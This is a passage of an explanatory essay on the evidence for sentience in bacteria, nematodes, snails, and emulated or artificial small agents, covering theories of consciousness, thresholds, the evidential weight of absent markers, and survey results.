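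Nesin and Chandrankunnel describe this as a memory stored over generations. Robinson and colleagues attribute it to natural selection, which favoured mutations that happened to link the two responses. On their account, no individual cell has learned anything, just as a hare whose coat turns white in autumn hasn't learned that snow is coming. To demonstrate learning, researchers would have to expose cells to an unfamiliar pairing, such as warmth followed by extra oxygen, and show that the same cells changed their response before selection could act.

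Shared chemistry can be misleading too. The soil bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* swims towards GABA, which carries signals between neurons in animals. According to Robinson and colleagues, it does so because plant roots release GABA and the bacterium infects roots.

In 2022 Reber, František Baluška and William Miller claimed that bacteria fit the eight criteria for animal sentience "very nicely" if the references to nerves are deleted and "animal" becomes "organism". Birch checked the earlier work they relied on, including a 2021 review by Reber and Baluška. The only data it cited for avoidance learning in single-celled organisms were Jennings's observations from the early 1900s of *Stentor*, which is no more closely related to bacteria than people are. Dexter and colleagues later confirmed the behaviour Jennings described, but not that it involves learning.

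The review's section on decision-making cited a single source, a magazine article about random variation in which genes *E. coli* turns on. The article's author had playfully suggested that the bacteria have free will, but Reber and Baluška cited the article as evidence that they literally do.

Rewriting the criteria to leave out nerves also removes much of their value. The first three then require little more than detecting harm and combining that signal with others. *E. coli* might also pass a loose test for trade-offs, since it can settle on a direction when different chemicals draw it in different directions. But it does this by combining their effects on one signalling system, and Brown and Birch discounted the nematode's trade-off for much the same reason. The learning criterion is harder to meet, because it requires more demanding kinds of learning than simple association, and Robinson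 and colleagues find no convincing evidence that bacteria can learn even simple associations.

Birch concludes that sentience in single-celled organisms is speculation without empirical support, and classes them as neither sentience candidates nor investigation priorities. This seems right for bacteria. The conditioning experiments on *Paramecium* make the case for ciliates only slightly stronger.

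Robinson and colleagues add that a bacterium doesn't make choices, because its current state determines what it does and any differences between cells come from random variation in their proteins. This is one of their weaker arguments, because a person's brain state may also determine what they do, and neurons vary randomly too, as Nesin and Chandrankunnel point out in their defence of the theory.

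Nesin and Chandrankunnel also argue that bacterial signalling pathways converge and diverge as brain pathways do, which makes behaviour flexible and may indicate conscious decisions. For example, the cholera bacterium switches to group behaviour only when two different signalling chemicals have both bound to their receptors. This does combine information, but so does a bank vault that opens only with two keys. Many unconscious processes in the human brain also have converging and diverging pathways, so such pathways alone can't make a decision conscious.

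The idea still has supporters. *On the origin of Earth's Universal BioConsciousness*, from February 2026, claims that growing evidence ties consciousness to life itself and that consciousness began with the first cells, about 3.8 billion years ago. But the age of those cells is evidence of when consciousness began only if there is separate evidence that they were conscious.

### Whether sentience could have emerged later

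Feinberg's answer to the emergentist's dilemma is that new properties emerge in biology all the time. Life itself emerged from chemicals that weren't alive. He thinks sentience developed in three broad stages:

| Stage | When it began | Examples | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single cells | About 3.5 billion years ago | *E. coli*, *Stentor* | Sensing but not sentient |
| Simple nervous systems | About 570 million years ago | Nematodes, sea slugs | "Presentient" |
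| Complex brains | 560–520 million years ago | Vertebrates, insects, crabs, octopuses | Sentient |

Brains in the third group have roughly 100,000 neurons or more, many specialised cell types, and several levels that send signals back and forth. Feinberg thinks this interaction makes sentience possible.

Reber and colleagues object that nobody has identified what neurons can do, and other cells can't, to create consciousness. Feinberg offers an answer, and it shows that a new trait can appear gradually, without a miracle. The comparison with life is limited, though, because biologists can see how growth and reproduction follow from a cell's chemistry but can't yet see how feeling follows from adding neurons and connections between them. Feinberg's stages could be right about when sentience appeared without explaining how.

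Mallatt and colleagues argue that supporters of cell sentience make another mistake by assuming that a cell's actions must be either rigid and robotic or conscious. Cells can adjust their behaviour in complex ways through ordinary chemistry, as *E. coli* does when it resets its receptors, so flexibility alone doesn't show that a cell is conscious.

### One person and thirty trillion cells

A human body contains roughly 30 trillion human cells. If each one is sentient, the theory has to explain how they relate to the single person who feels a toothache. Reber and colleagues say that a human mind is made up of the consciousness of individual cells. They note that conscious perception involves sharing information widely across the brain, and compare this with the way a single cell integrates information.

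General anaesthesia makes it hard to believe that an animal's sentience is simply the sum of its cells' sentience. An anaesthetised patient has almost exactly the same living cells as before the anaesthetic but usually feels nothing. Jablonka and Ginsburg ask how sentient cells could make up both a conscious animal and an unconscious one, and what it would mean for a living bacterium to be unconscious.

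A defender could reply that the cells are anaesthetised along with the patient. *A litmus test for plant consciousness*, published in October 2025, notes that anaesthetics can affect single cells. But people also lose consciousness in dreamless sleep, with no drug acting on their cells. The number of cells doesn't explain the difference between conscious and unconscious states either. The cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons, and people born without one are still conscious.

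Even if every cell were sentient, that wouldn't be enough to make a person sentient. The way neurons interact must matter, and researchers developing brain-based theories are already trying to work out how. If the right interactions produce a human subject, it is unclear what the sentience of each neuron would add. *A litmus test for plant consciousness* separates the question of whether cells are sentient from the question of when their combined activity forms a unified whole.

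Robinson and colleagues report a related objection, that reflexes and other unconscious processes would be impossible if every neuron were conscious. This doesn't follow, because a neuron's experiences wouldn't automatically belong to the person. But anyone who defends cell sentience this way has to accept that each person's head contains billions of other subjects whose experiences that person never has.

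Reber and colleagues go further and say that cells in a body can cooperate only if each one knows that the others know things. Robinson and colleagues ask how a cell could know something that most large-brained mammals apparently can't. Cooperation doesn't seem to require such knowledge. For example, a muscle cell takes up sugar when insulin binds to its receptors, and it doesn't need to know that the cells in the pancreas know anything.

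### The hard problem in a smaller place

The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why any physical process comes with experience. Reber considers this problem a category error that arises because people think of the mind as something added to an organism. In his view, experience is an inherent property of certain kinds of living matter, just as gravity is an inherent property of mass.

Ball (2016), in *No help on the hard problem*, replies that even if there is something it is like to be a bacterium, one can still ask why it feels that way rather than some other way, or no way at all. Philosophers who argue, as some have since the 1950s, that pain simply is a brain state face the same question.

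Ball contrasts this with the discovery that water is H₂O. Someone who understands how the molecules behave together can see why a large number of them would have the familiar features of water. Nobody can see in the same way why a flexible wall, sensitivity and movement would amount to an inner life. Some philosophers think the puzzle only reflects the peculiar way people think about their own experiences. Ball points out that this reply, if it works, helps brain-based theories as much as Reber's.

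Reber admits that his theory needs a miracle too, but calls it a very small one. The step from no experience to some experience is no smaller in a cell than in a brain, even though a cell is simpler and has less machinery to understand. The psychologist Max Velmans similarly argues that consciousness still appears suddenly in Reber's theory. He suggests avoiding this by treating consciousness as being as basic as matter and energy, which is a form of panpsychism.

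Ball still thinks that studying very simple organisms might provide a clue, and chemotaxis is a good test of that. Biologists can follow the process from the receptor to the motor and haven't found a step that would work differently if the cell felt nothing. Comparing a sentient bacterium with a living one that felt nothing would help. But if every living cell is sentient, the only possible comparison is with an anaesthetised cell, which would be as hard to interpret as an anaesthetised flytrap.

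## A worm in software and other very small artificial agents

Reber and colleagues think that only living cells can be conscious. According to many other theories, experience depends on what a nervous system does, whatever it is made of, so a computer program that did the same things might have experiences too. *C. elegans* is the natural animal to copy in software, because biologists have had a nearly complete map of its neurons since 1986.

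### Copying a worm from its wiring map

On 1 January 2010 the software engineer Giovanni Idili announced on Twitter that his new year's resolution was to simulate the worm's whole brain. He and several others started the OpenWorm project a year later, according to its own history, to build an open-source copy of the entire animal. For the nervous system, that means an emulation, a program that reproduces the workings of another system, as PC software can do for an old games console.

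In 2014 the project put an early version into a Lego robot. Sonar triggered the model's touch neurons when an object came near, and its motor neurons drove electric motors instead of muscles. Nobody had programmed the robot to behave in any particular way, but Birch recounts that it stopped when its nose was stimulated, moved forwards or backwards depending on which touch sensor was active, and moved forwards when its food sensor was active. These responses are not very impressive. A few interneurons link the worm's touch neurons to the neurons that drive it forwards and backwards, so a model that keeps those links can easily turn a touch into a movement, much as a toy car with a bumper switch does.

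David Dalrymple, who ran a parallel project, wrote in 2011 that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. It was still open in 2025, according to Asterisk's *We can, must, and will simulate nematode brains*, an essay by a researcher working on the problem. The main difficulty is that the map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly. Biologists made it with electron microscopes, which need dead, sliced tissue. For decades, they could measure a living neuron's electrical properties only by attaching an electrode to it, which is feasible for about three neurons at a time.

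In 2004 a team in Hiroshima used machine learning to find connection strengths that made a simulated worm respond properly to a poke on the head. But many sets of strengths would pass such a test. For example, a signal that passes through two synapses comes out six times as strong whether their strengths are 2 and 3 or 1 and 6. A real worm's connection strengths also change as it learns, so a model with fixed strengths can't learn.

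Some of the worm's computation happens inside single neurons. To steer towards a smell, the worm sweeps its head from side to side. In one interneuron, one part tracks the head's position, another tracks the strength of the smell, and the cell combines the two. A model that treats each neuron as a single point leaves this out.

Neurons also release chemicals that carry signals at a distance, outside the wiring. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head. Because of these chemicals, the signals often took different routes from those the wiring map predicted. A copy built only from synapses would therefore lack the tyramine loop through which hunger affects the worm's choice between reaching food and avoiding harm.

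### Worms and flies in software today

In a February roadmap, OpenWorm (2026) describes a working model of a worm with 302 identical neurons, 95 muscles and a soft body made of about 100,000 particles. A standard run simulates 15 milliseconds. According to the roadmap, the model's speed and posture are within 15% of a real worm's. However, signals travel only from the neurons to the body, so nothing that happens to the body affects the neurons. The project aimed to replace the identical neurons with 128 distinct types by September 2026, and to add touch and neuropeptides by December.

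Other groups have joined a simulated nervous system to a simulated body. BAAIWorm, a Chinese model published in 2024, connects 136 detailed neurons to a body and its surroundings in a closed loop, and reproduces the worm's zigzag movement. *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (2025) uses nearly the whole wiring map and lets forces on the body alter neural activity. Without using the wiring map, other researchers trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best network could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead.

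Zanichelli and colleagues would call that last model a simulation, because it matches the worm's outputs without reproducing what causes them. An emulation has to reproduce the causes too. They compare a simulation to a language model trained on someone's diary, which could imitate the writer's style but would probably give a made-up answer about a childhood memory the diary never mentioned. Their minimum for an emulation includes accurate wiring, neurons with internal parts, connections that change with experience, and interacting chemical signals. None of the models they scored did well on every measure. An emulation of the worm would also be hard to check thoroughly, since nobody has recorded much more than half of its neurons at once.

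Models of the fruit fly are far larger. One is based on the wiring of about 140,000 neurons. Stimulating its sugar-detecting neurons activated those that extend the fly's mouthparts, as in a real fly. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a simulated body. The emulation had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, called it "a real uploaded animal" and said the company took seriously the possibility that it had experiences, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026).

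Neuroscientists objected. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that Eon had combined existing models of the fly's brain and body, and that critics asked how the brain controlled the body without the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. That September, after the release of a new wiring map, hobbyists posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations with available code lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had been trained on one music track, couldn't play others and made little use of what it saw. Mineault says that virtual fly brains are not conscious. These technical failings make the demonstrations poor evidence of consciousness, but they don't settle whether a better copy would be conscious.

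### What a faithful copy would inherit

Birch argues that a faithful copy should have the same standing as the original. A copied worm would be at most an investigation priority, like the worm itself. But if researchers emulated an adult insect's brain neuron by neuron, and the copy showed the behaviours that made the insect a sentience candidate, Birch would treat the copy as a candidate too, whether it controlled a robot or a virtual body. None of the fly models above has shown that range of behaviour.

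The argument assumes that copying everything needed to produce an animal's behaviour would, or at least might, copy its sentience too, even if the copy is made of a different material. Birch accepts that sentience could depend on finer details that make no difference to behaviour. But he thinks the assumption is a realistic possibility, which is all candidacy requires.

Several views deny that running the right program is enough for consciousness. The philosophers Searle and Block think consciousness has a biological basis that scientists don't yet understand, so a program could do everything a worm does and still not be conscious. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another, and a computer's chips don't affect one another as a worm's neurons do, whatever program they run.

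McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, argues that both camps overestimate what the evidence shows. This is a harder challenge for Birch than outright denial, because sentience candidacy requires positive evidence. Birch's evidence is that credible theories describe human consciousness as a kind of information processing. But the experiments behind those theories all studied living brains, so they can't show whether the processing would be enough for consciousness without living tissue.

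Birch also thinks that behaviour is more trustworthy evidence in an emulation than in a language model, because a copied fly has no human writing about feelings to imitate. He is right about a copy built from measurements of neurons, but the Hiroshima team chose the connection strengths in its model to produce the right response to a poke. If someone tuned a virtual fly until it guarded its wounds, the guarding would show only that the tuning had worked. Behaviour not used to fit the model would be much better evidence.

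### Theories that a few neurons can satisfy

A program might also qualify as conscious without copying any animal, if it had the feature that a theory identifies with consciousness. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner claim in *Consciousness & the small network argument* (2007) that for each of the leading models they considered, a very small network has the required feature but isn't plausibly conscious.

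| Proposed basis of consciousness | A network that has it |
|---|---|
| Signals that loop back | Two neurons, each connected to the other |
| Neurons firing in synchrony | Three connected neurons |
| A loop between perception and action | Two neurons, acting as a thermostat's sensor and switch |
| Competition that settles into a stable pattern | Seven neurons |
| Complex activity in loosely linked clusters | Nine neurons in three groups |

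Crosby, in *Why Artificial Consciousness Matters?*, turns this into a general check called the Roomba test, after the robot vacuum cleaner. It applies to any theory on which consciousness doesn't depend on what a system is made of. The theory's supporters have to describe the simplest possible system that implements it and decide whether that system is conscious. If nobody can describe such a system, the theory is too vague.

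Hakwan Lau's theory, perceptual reality monitoring, is easy to test this way. According to the theory, a perception is conscious when a second system monitors the perceptual system and classifies its activity as a reliable sign of the outside world, rather than as noise or something the brain generated itself.

Suppose a visual unit adds up the signals from a light sensor and an "imagery" unit. A monitor subtracts the imagery signal from the total and outputs "real" if at least 0.5 is left. Otherwise, it outputs "imagined" if the total is at least 0.5 and "noise" if the total is lower.

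| Situation | Visual unit | After subtracting imagery | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| The light is on | 1 | 1 | Real |
| The light is off and the imagery unit is on | 1 | 0 | Imagined |
| Both are off, but the sensor flickers | 0.1 | 0.1 | Noise |

Six units are enough for this, including one for each output. Lau accepts that the theory implies "very simple computer programs and robots may be conscious". Birch suggests that sentience would also require a similar monitor for evaluations. Another six units could provide one for a damage gauge.

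One reply is to accept the result. Crosby notes that integrated information theory attributes some consciousness to a small set of connected logic gates, and the theory's supporters accept this. *Cognitive theories of consciousness and the trivial realization argument* (2015) describes a harder case. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large but very simple network of identical gates could score arbitrarily high on the theory's measure, and Giulio Tononi, who devised the theory, accepted that too.

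Accepting such results is consistent, but it leaves open how many subjects there are. Herzog and colleagues ask what happens when someone connects two conscious three-neuron networks. The result might be one subject, two, or a new one for every loop. The jellyfish's four rhopalia raise the same problem on a larger scale. A theory that counts any two-neuron loop as conscious will also count the worm, the jellyfish and a severed spinal cord. It can't distinguish between them unless it also specifies how much experience each has, or what kind.

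A second reply adds a condition about size or richness. Size alone doesn't help much. Herzog and colleagues imagine ten billion neurons in a line, each connected only to its neighbours, and see no reason to think the line would be more conscious than three neurons. Requiring richness is more promising. Lau also requires the monitor to belong to a rational agent with beliefs, desires and plans, and the six-unit network isn't one. But Birch points out that on undemanding accounts of belief and desire, a fairly simple program could have those too. Global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, requires systems for sensing, acting, evaluating and remembering. A working group that included Birch found no obvious technical barrier to building a minimal system of this kind.

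Herzog and colleagues prefer a third reply, that the theories are incomplete. On this view, looping signals may be necessary for consciousness, but something else is also needed, and nobody knows what. This fits the way researchers arrived at the theories. They compared conscious and unconscious processing in people who already had everything else that consciousness requires, so the comparisons would not have revealed what those other requirements are. An incomplete theory can therefore explain which of a person's brain states are conscious without settling whether a worm has any conscious states.

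The argument assumes that the small networks feel nothing, much as Irvine assumed about the worm. This assumption has more support than Irvine's, because the human spinal cord contains loops of two neurons, and patients report no feeling from a severed cord. Someone could still argue that the cord has experiences the person can't report.

### Small agents compared with the worm

Artificial agents that learn or evolve don't need to copy an animal or follow a theory. Birch's example is a study in which simulated robots evolved ways to coordinate. A network of 410 artificial neurons controlled each robot. Connection strengths changed between generations but stayed fixed during each robot's life. Other agents use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the connections to increase a numerical reward.

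| Feature | Small artificial agent | *C. elegans* |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 410 in Birch's example | 302 |
| Types of neuron | Usually one or a few | More than 100 |
| Work done by one neuron | Adds up its inputs and passes on a number | Can handle different information in different parts of the cell |
| Signals | Usually only along connections | Synapses, gap junctions and drifting chemicals |
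| Learning within a lifetime | None in Birch's example; from rewards in reinforcement learning | Habituation, and associations with food and harm |
| Needs | None, unless the programmer adds them | Hunger, which changes its response to harm |
| States of the whole system | Usually none | Sleep and waking |
| Body | Often a few simulated sensors and motors | Living tissue that harm can damage |

The robots have more neurons than the worm, but they are simpler in almost every other way. Reinforcement learning removes one of these differences, and a programmer can remove others with little work. For example, a program might explore a maze with two arms and store two numbers for each: 10 units of food and 6 of harm for the left arm, and 3 units of food and no harm for the right. The program then multiplies each arm's food by its hunger level, subtracts the harm, and picks the arm with the higher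 score.

| State | Left arm | Right arm | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed (hunger = 0.5) | 5 − 6 = −1 | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 | Right |
| Hungry (hunger = 1) | 10 − 6 = 4 | 3 − 0 = 3 | Left |

This program weighs remembered food against remembered harm, and its choice changes with hunger. No worm has yet been shown to do that, but few people would think that a program that stores four numbers feels anything. The same result would still be stronger evidence of sentience in a worm, because nobody wrote the worm's rule to pass the test, and its neurons share an ancestry with those of animals that almost certainly feel pain.

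Birch imagines virtual agents about as complex as fruit flies, with around 100,000 neurons each, that evolve for thousands of generations in a realistic environment. Although nobody programmed or intended them to, they start to tend their injuries, avoid places where they were hurt and weigh harm against reward. Birch would count them as sentience candidates, because they had never encountered a real insect and so couldn't be imitating one.

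That would be much stronger evidence than the maze program provides. But evolution can also produce fixed rules that balance benefits against drawbacks without any feeling, as Brown and Birch note about animals. Unlike researchers who study crabs, those studying a virtual agent could read every connection strength and rerun the agent's life with any connection removed. They could then find out whether its wound-tending and trade-offs relied on a shared representation of harm or on separate rules that had evolved one at a time.

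## Where theories draw the line, and what missing evidence shows

According to some theories of consciousness, a few neurons can be enough, while other theories rule out nematodes, jellyfish and everything simpler. The answer depends on which feature each theory requires, and there are good reasons not to settle the question by counting how many theories support each answer.

### Five thresholds

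The neuroscientist Bjorn Merker traces human consciousness to the midbrain, which evolved long before the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. In his theory, the midbrain combines information from the senses into a model of the body moving among objects. Barron and Klein use this theory to argue that insects have experience, because a region of the insect brain called the central complex seems to build a similar model.

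In *The search for invertebrate consciousness*, Birch (2020) finds the human evidence for Merker's theory weak. Much of it consists of carers' reports that children born with severe damage to the cortex recognised their siblings and responded to them with emotion. These children can't report their experiences themselves, and they have varying amounts of cortex left. There is also evidence against the theory from some people with a damaged visual cortex but an intact midbrain, who say they see nothing in part of their visual field yet guess better than chance about what is there.

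Feinberg and Mallatt (2013), in *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period*, set the threshold for consciousness at brains that form sensory images. In these brains, several levels of neurons preserve the layout of the body or the visual field, so neighbouring points activate neighbouring neurons. *Consciousness in Jawless Fishes* lists further criteria from their work, including attention and, for feelings, operant learning and reward systems.

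According to Branding, in *Can a marker approach exclude?*, Feinberg and Mallatt excluded roundworms in 2016 partly because the worms didn't seem to make trade-offs or give themselves painkillers or rewards. The first reason no longer holds, because Ghosh and colleagues showed, also in 2016, that *C. elegans* weighs the risk of drying out against the smell of food. But the worm still doesn't meet the neural criteria, because nobody has found the required kind of sensory maps in it.

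Unlimited associative learning is a behavioural threshold. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, define it as the capacity to learn practically limitless numbers of rewarded actions and associations among stimuli. Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, call it a "transition marker", a sign that a lineage has evolved from non-conscious to conscious life. *Consciousness*, a paper from November 2025, reports that researchers have found this kind of learning in every vertebrate they tested, in some arthropods, and in octopuses, squid and cuttlefish.

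A large gap separates simple conditioning from unlimited associative learning. *Is There Something It's Like to Be a Garden Snail?* (Schwitzgebel, 2020) describes a land slug that learned to avoid a blend of two odours but stayed attracted to each odour on its own. That goes beyond linking one stimulus to one outcome, but it is probably not unlimited. Ginsburg and Jablonka accept that land slugs and snails are in a "gray area" and might have a very low level of consciousness.

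The evidence for global workspace theory comes mostly from experiments that compare what happens in people's brains when they do and don't notice a stimulus. Birch argues that these experiments show, at most, that broadcasting information throughout a healthy human brain is enough for consciousness. They don't show how many of the receiving systems, such as those for speech, planning and reasoning, an animal needs to be conscious. If any broadcast at all were enough, very simple robots would be conscious, while requiring the full human set of systems would rule out every other animal.

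Integrated information theory, which a few logic gates can satisfy, sets by far the lowest threshold. Schwitzgebel calls it very nearly panpsychist.

| | Midbrain theory | Feinberg and Mallatt's criteria | Unlimited associative learning | Global workspace theory | Integrated information theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Threshold** | A unified model of the body moving through space | A complex brain with sensory maps, or learning based on rewards and punishments | Open-ended learning about new stimuli and actions | Broadcast of information to many systems | More information in the whole than in its parts |
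| **Bacterium** | No | No | No | Not settled | Probably yes |
| ***Stentor*** | No | No | No | Not settled | Probably yes |
| **Plant** | No | No | No | Not settled | Not settled |
| ***Hydra*** | No | No | No | Not settled | Not settled |
| **Box jellyfish** | Probably no | No | No | Not settled | Not settled |
| **Nematode** | No | No | No | Not settled | Probably yes |
| **Bee** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not settled | Probably yes |

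Few theorists have assessed all seven organisms, so many of these verdicts come from applying a theory's threshold to what biologists know about the organism. A box jellyfish steers around obstacles, but it could do so without modelling its own body. The verdicts under integrated information theory are uncertain because nobody has fully calculated its measure for any of these organisms. Some part of a plant or jellyfish, perhaps a single cell or rhopalium, would probably qualify, but it is unclear whether the whole organism would.

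The "no" verdicts on unlimited associative learning follow only if consciousness first evolved together with this kind of learning, as the theory's proponents think. *Consciousness* states that simpler learning doesn't entail consciousness, which leaves open whether organisms limited to simpler learning are conscious.

Feinberg and Mallatt's criteria pick out much the same animals as unlimited associative learning does. *Gut consciousness*, published in October 2026, claims that no worked-out account places the origin of experience before the Cambrian period, which began about 540 million years ago. Reber's theory places it with the first cells, so the claim is true only if his theory doesn't count as worked out. The agreement between the other accounts is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they were built on similar ideas about what human consciousness involves.

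### Why the verdicts can't simply be averaged

Three of the five theories in the table exclude the nematode, one probably includes it, and one gives no verdict. This tally can't be converted into a probability that the worm is conscious, because the theories aren't equally well supported and a theory that gives no verdict can't be counted as half in favor.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives a 10% chance to theories on which the worm is conscious, 50% to theories on which it isn't, and 40% to global workspace theory. The first group adds 10 percentage points to the worm's probability of being conscious, and the second adds nothing. Global workspace theory could add anything from 0 to 40 points, depending on how much broadcasting consciousness requires. The total is therefore between 10% and 50%, and global workspace theory provides no way to narrow that range.

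The philosopher Henry Shevlin calls a deeper version of this difficulty the specificity problem. Researchers build theories of consciousness mainly by studying people, so it is unclear whether they are learning what consciousness requires in general or only how it works in humans. Someone who had studied flight only in birds might conclude that it requires feathers and that bats can't fly. Watching a bat would correct this mistake, but nobody can check in the same way whether a jellyfish feels anything.

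To build a general theory of consciousness, researchers would need examples from many species, and they would need to know which of those species were conscious. But to know that about a jellyfish or a worm, they would probably need a general theory already. Branding describes this as a catch-22.

Birch identifies a related trade-off he calls the dilemma of demandingness, in which a theory tends to lose support as it becomes more useful for judging whether a bee or a worm is conscious. The best-supported claims about what is enough for consciousness describe nearly everything a healthy human brain does, so they are little help with other animals. Less demanding claims, such as Merker's, apply to many more animals, but the evidence for them has to come from people or animals that can't report what they experience.

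### A garden snail and three possible answers

Schwitzgebel applies these worries to the common garden snail, which has about 60,000 neurons in its central nervous system. Snails can do considerably more than anyone has shown a nematode can do. They coordinate information from more than one sense, return to a home range, and balance feeding against mating according to how hungry and aroused they are. If a snail learns that the smells of apple and pear go together and then encounters pear with a tasty piece of carrot, it will respond more to apple as well.

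Schwitzgebel thinks there are three plausible answers to whether the snail is conscious: yes, no and "gong", which means rejecting the question. We might have to reject it because it rests on a confused idea of consciousness, or because the snail is an in-between case to which neither "yes" nor "no" applies.

One argument that snails are conscious is that if dogs are conscious, their experiences are presumably quite complex, so there are probably simpler animals with simpler experiences. The same seems true of mice, lizards and bees. Wherever someone draws the line between conscious and non-conscious animals, either consciousness disappears suddenly between two similar animals, or some animals have rich senses and only the faintest experience. Schwitzgebel finds neither option attractive, which suggests that the line is below the snail.

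This argument is weakened by the fact that people can process a great deal of sensory information without experiencing it. Some species might process sensory information without experiencing anything at all. The argument also provides no lower limit on what has experience. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose reasoning Schwitzgebel adapts, has suggested that experience might extend down as far as thermostats.

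Schwitzgebel uses the human gut to make it easier to imagine that a snail isn't conscious. The gut contains about half a billion neurons, thousands of times as many as the snail's central nervous system, and can keep working after it is cut off from the brain. Yet few people think the gut has experiences of its own. Some theories also hold that a creature is conscious only if it in some way represents its own mental states, which a snail may be unable to do.

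Schwitzgebel doesn't think current theories can rule out any of the three answers. People choose theories partly by whether they fit what they already believe about familiar cases. Most people would reject a theory on which protons are conscious or dogs aren't, however elegant it was. People who start out thinking consciousness is common will therefore believe different theories than people who think it is rare, and neither group has much evidence that should persuade the other.

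The human evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose researchers found that human consciousness depends on three features of the brain, and that a snail had a rough version of each. They could stress the similarities and conclude that the snail is conscious, or stress the differences and conclude that it isn't. Because snails can't report what they experience, as people can, researchers couldn't use such reports to find out which differences matter.

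Schwitzgebel's argument applies even more strongly to jellyfish and plants, which are less like people than snails are. But three answers can all be possible without being equally likely. He is moderately confident that dogs are conscious and protons aren't, mostly on common-sense grounds.

People with different starting points might also agree on some kinds of evidence. Birch proposes looking for a cluster of abilities that conscious perception seems to help with in people, then testing whether they disappear together when the experimenter masks a stimulus, for example by quickly following it with another. If a bee lost the same abilities under masking that people do, that would be evidence of a similar division between conscious and unconscious perception in bees. The method is less useful for an organism with none of these abilities, because masking would have nothing to remove.

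### When an organism lacks the markers

Branding uses the term "exclusion question" for the problem of what to conclude about such an organism. On the symmetry view, having enough markers is evidence that an organism is conscious, and a well-established lack of them is evidence that it isn't. On the asymmetry view, markers can count in favour of consciousness, but their absence shows nothing. Which view someone takes depends partly on how they think researchers should choose markers.

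One way to draw the line is to take markers from a theory of human consciousness. Brian Key has argued, for instance, that fish don't feel pain because they lack the brain structures that produce it in people. The argument works only if no other structure could produce pain. If consciousness can arise in several ways, an animal without the human mechanism might still be conscious. Theory-based markers therefore tend to lead to the asymmetry view, unless researchers can show that consciousness arises in only one way or find a theory that covers all the ways it can arise.

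Markers can also come from analogy. In earlier work, Andrews suggested starting with the features that make people recognise minds in one another, such as facial expressions, and then looking for other traits that tend to accompany them. This starting sample may be unrepresentative, since people may be bad at recognising minds in creatures that don't move and look like them. An animal could then lack every marker on the list because the list was based on the wrong animals, which again supports the asymmetry view.

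Supporters of analogy could avoid this conclusion if some traits counted directly against consciousness. The philosopher Michael Tye regards the nematode's tiny number of neurons as such a trait. Birch asks how anyone could identify these traits without already knowing a lot about what consciousness requires.

A third way is to ask what consciousness does. Birch suggests that it helps people learn across a gap in time, quickly reverse what they have learned, and connect information from different senses. If it does the same for other animals, an animal that can do none of these things is probably not conscious. This approach leads most naturally to the symmetry view, because researchers can observe that an animal lacks an ability. Branding objects that a trait can have different uses in different lineages. The protein keratin forms scales in reptiles and hooves in some mammals, and the uses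 of consciousness might vary just as much.

Branding thinks that all three approaches can be useful but that none can exclude an organism. That may be right about ruling consciousness out with confidence, but a missing marker can still lower the probability. It does so only to the extent that a sentient organism of that kind would be expected to show the marker. The following invented example starts with a 10% chance that an organism is sentient.

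| Marker | Chance of showing it if sentient | Chance of showing it if not | Probability of sentience if found | Probability if a thorough search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common in sentient organisms of this kind | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% |
| Rare, but very rarely found without sentience | 5% | 0.1% | 85% | 9.6% |
| Equally common either way | 20% | 20% | 10% | 10% |

The 2.7% in the top row is 0.1 × 0.2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8). The middle row is the best case for the asymmetry view. Finding such a marker would be strong evidence of sentience, but failing to find it would lower the probability only a little, because most sentient organisms of that kind lack it too. The probability must fall at least slightly if finding the marker would have raised it.

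This helps explain why the same missing trait can matter for one organism and not for another. Plants couldn't limp even if they were sentient, so their not limping isn't evidence either way. But we might expect a sentient plant to grow towards something that relieved a wound. If plants never did this in careful experiments that gave them a fair chance to, that would be evidence against plant sentience, though perhaps only weak evidence, since a plant might feel pain without being able to learn where relief came from.

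Nobody has explained what a sentient bacterium would do differently from one that felt nothing. If it would do nothing differently, neither the presence nor the absence of a behaviour is evidence about whether bacteria are sentient. Someone who thinks bacterial sentience is unlikely must then rely on theory or on a low starting probability.

Failing to find a trait is much weaker evidence of its absence when the trait is hard to find or the search has been poor. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, notes that scientists had not identified nociceptors in sharks, which plainly detect and respond to harm. Nematodes are much better studied, so their failures at trace conditioning probably count slightly against sentience.

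### How philosophers and scientists divide

The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked academic philosophers which groups have at least some conscious members. In *A survey of views about infant consciousness*, Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers (2026) asked almost the same question at two consciousness conferences in 2025 and received 247 responses. They compare their results with the PhilPapers figures and with a 2018–19 survey of members of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness.

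| Group | Philosophers, 2020 | Association survey, 2018–19 | Conference attendees, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats (dogs in 2018–19) | 89% | 91% | 92% |
| Fish | 65% | 60% | 74% |
| Flies | 35% | Not asked | 48% |
| Worms | 24% | 26% | 41% |
| Amoebae | Not asked | 14% | Not asked |
| Plants (trees in 2018–19) | 7% | 8% | 21% |
| Particles (rocks in 2018–19) | 2% | 3% | 5% |

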